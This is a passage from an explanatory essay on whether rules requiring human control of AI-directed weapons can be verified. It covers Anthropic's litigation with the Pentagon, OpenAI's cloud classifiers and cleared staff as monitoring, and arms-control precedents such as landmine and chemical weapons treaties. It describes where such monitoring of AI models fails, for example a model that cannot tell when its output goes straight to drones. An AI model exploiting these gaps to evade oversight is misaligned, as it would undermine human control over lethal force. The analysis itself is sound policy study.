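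The technical findings are compatible because a company can shape a model during training and still be unable to watch or change it after handing it over. Training could therefore limit some uses, but only those the model can recognize. A request to rank sixty buildings by military importance looks the same whether an officer will study each building or a program will send the whole list to drones.

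On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* on 18 November that the government opposed the request. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. Seventeen former national security officials urged the court to reconsider, warning that the designation could discourage developers from setting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

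Anthropic's competitor OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026 and claims to have better means of checking. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that sort requests and can flag forbidden ones. OpenAI staff with security clearances also take part. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, one of which prohibits using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

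OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is narrower than the red line. It prohibits using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it may not cover a weapon that Directive 3000.09 allows to attack by itself. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to current laws and policies even if they change later. But in the published clauses, the directive's date appears in the sentence about testing, not the one about human control.

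OpenAI relies more on the cloud, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which it does not supply. That is true of a drone that has lost its link, but a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates to a drone whose link works. OpenAI's classifiers might flag such a request, which Anthropic could not do. They still could not show whether an officer read the model's answer before the drone acted on it.

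Even a supplier that noticed a violation might be unable to tell the public, because its staff would have seen it on a classified network. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, but outsiders might learn only that the contract had ended. The Pentagon could also switch suppliers, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Meta and Google have also quietly dropped long-standing commitments not to use AI in weapons or surveillance, according to Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*.

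### Whether a rule without inspectors is worthless

Arms-control experts insist on verification because a country that secretly keeps a forbidden weapon may defeat one that gave it up. Altmann points out that this fear can lead even an honest government to cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the sceptics' best example. *Confidence-Building Measures* lists it among treaties with third-party verification, but the convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it.

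The opposite argument is that most of IHL has no inspectors either. No organization checks whether gunners distinguish soldiers from civilians, yet armies teach the rule, their lawyers apply it to new weapons, and courts punish people who break it. In 2006 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia sentenced General Stanislav Galić to life in prison for a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians in Sarajevo. No treaty body had inspected his artillery, and the prosecutors relied heavily on witnesses. Gubrud and Altmann add that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, although none of these bans has compliance measures.

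| Rule | Who checks | What a violation leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons treaty | An international inspectorate | Stocks, factories, chemical traces and injuries |
| Landmine treaty | The parties, through reports and inquiries, with independent monitoring by campaigners | Mines in stores or in the ground |
| Ban on blinding lasers | No designated body | The device and its victims' eye injuries |
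| Duty to approve each target, if states adopted one | Undecided | Mainly records in the attacker's possession |

Surgeons can recognize the wound from an expanding bullet, and a blinded soldier is evidence of a laser. A person killed by a drone has the same injuries whether or not an operator approved the attack. Armies also lose little by giving up blinding lasers, whereas a drone that needs no operator can react faster and keep working under jamming. The good record of these older bans is therefore weak evidence that armies would obey a rule requiring human approval when obeying it might lose them a battle.

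The chemical weapons treaty has strong verification. Its inspectors visit declared sites, and in 2023 they confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. They could not prevent chemical attacks in Syria after the country joined the treaty in 2013, but investigators later attributed several of them to the Syrian air force. Soil samples and hospital patients provided evidence that the government could not withhold. Investigators of a drone strike have no similar test for whether a person approved it.

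The landmine treaty is a fairly close model because it already makes the legality of some weapons depend on whether a human triggers them. It bans mines that explode when a person steps on them or touches a tripwire. It allows a Claymore, a device that sprays steel balls, if a soldier sets it off by hand, but not if a tripwire does. A government can make its promise more credible by destroying its tripwire fuses, but no equivalent exists for software that anyone can copy back in seconds.

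The Mine Ban Treaty relies on penalties in national law, regular reports and a network of campaigners. Gubrud and Altmann describe the campaigners' Landmine Monitor as the treaty's de facto verification mechanism. Similarly, their own proposal would oblige soldiers and citizens to report violations. People inside an army may be the most realistic check on whether humans keep control, since almost everything the public knows about the reviews of Lavender's targets comes from officers who talked. A clear rule helps such people recognize a breach. If officers have orders to approve each target individually, they can tell that an order to stop doing so breaks the rule.

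A rule without inspectors can still change how an army trains, what it buys and whom it prosecutes, if the government broadly means to comply. But it cannot give a rival state much reason to trust that government, and a rival that expects cheating has a motive to keep autonomous modes of its own. To create that trust, states would need something like sealed records. The experts who must work out an instrument by 2028 could include such records, but the parties to the convention under which the experts meet have trouble even with its existing rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that procedural disagreements prevented the November conference from reviewing how the parties were implementing the convention.
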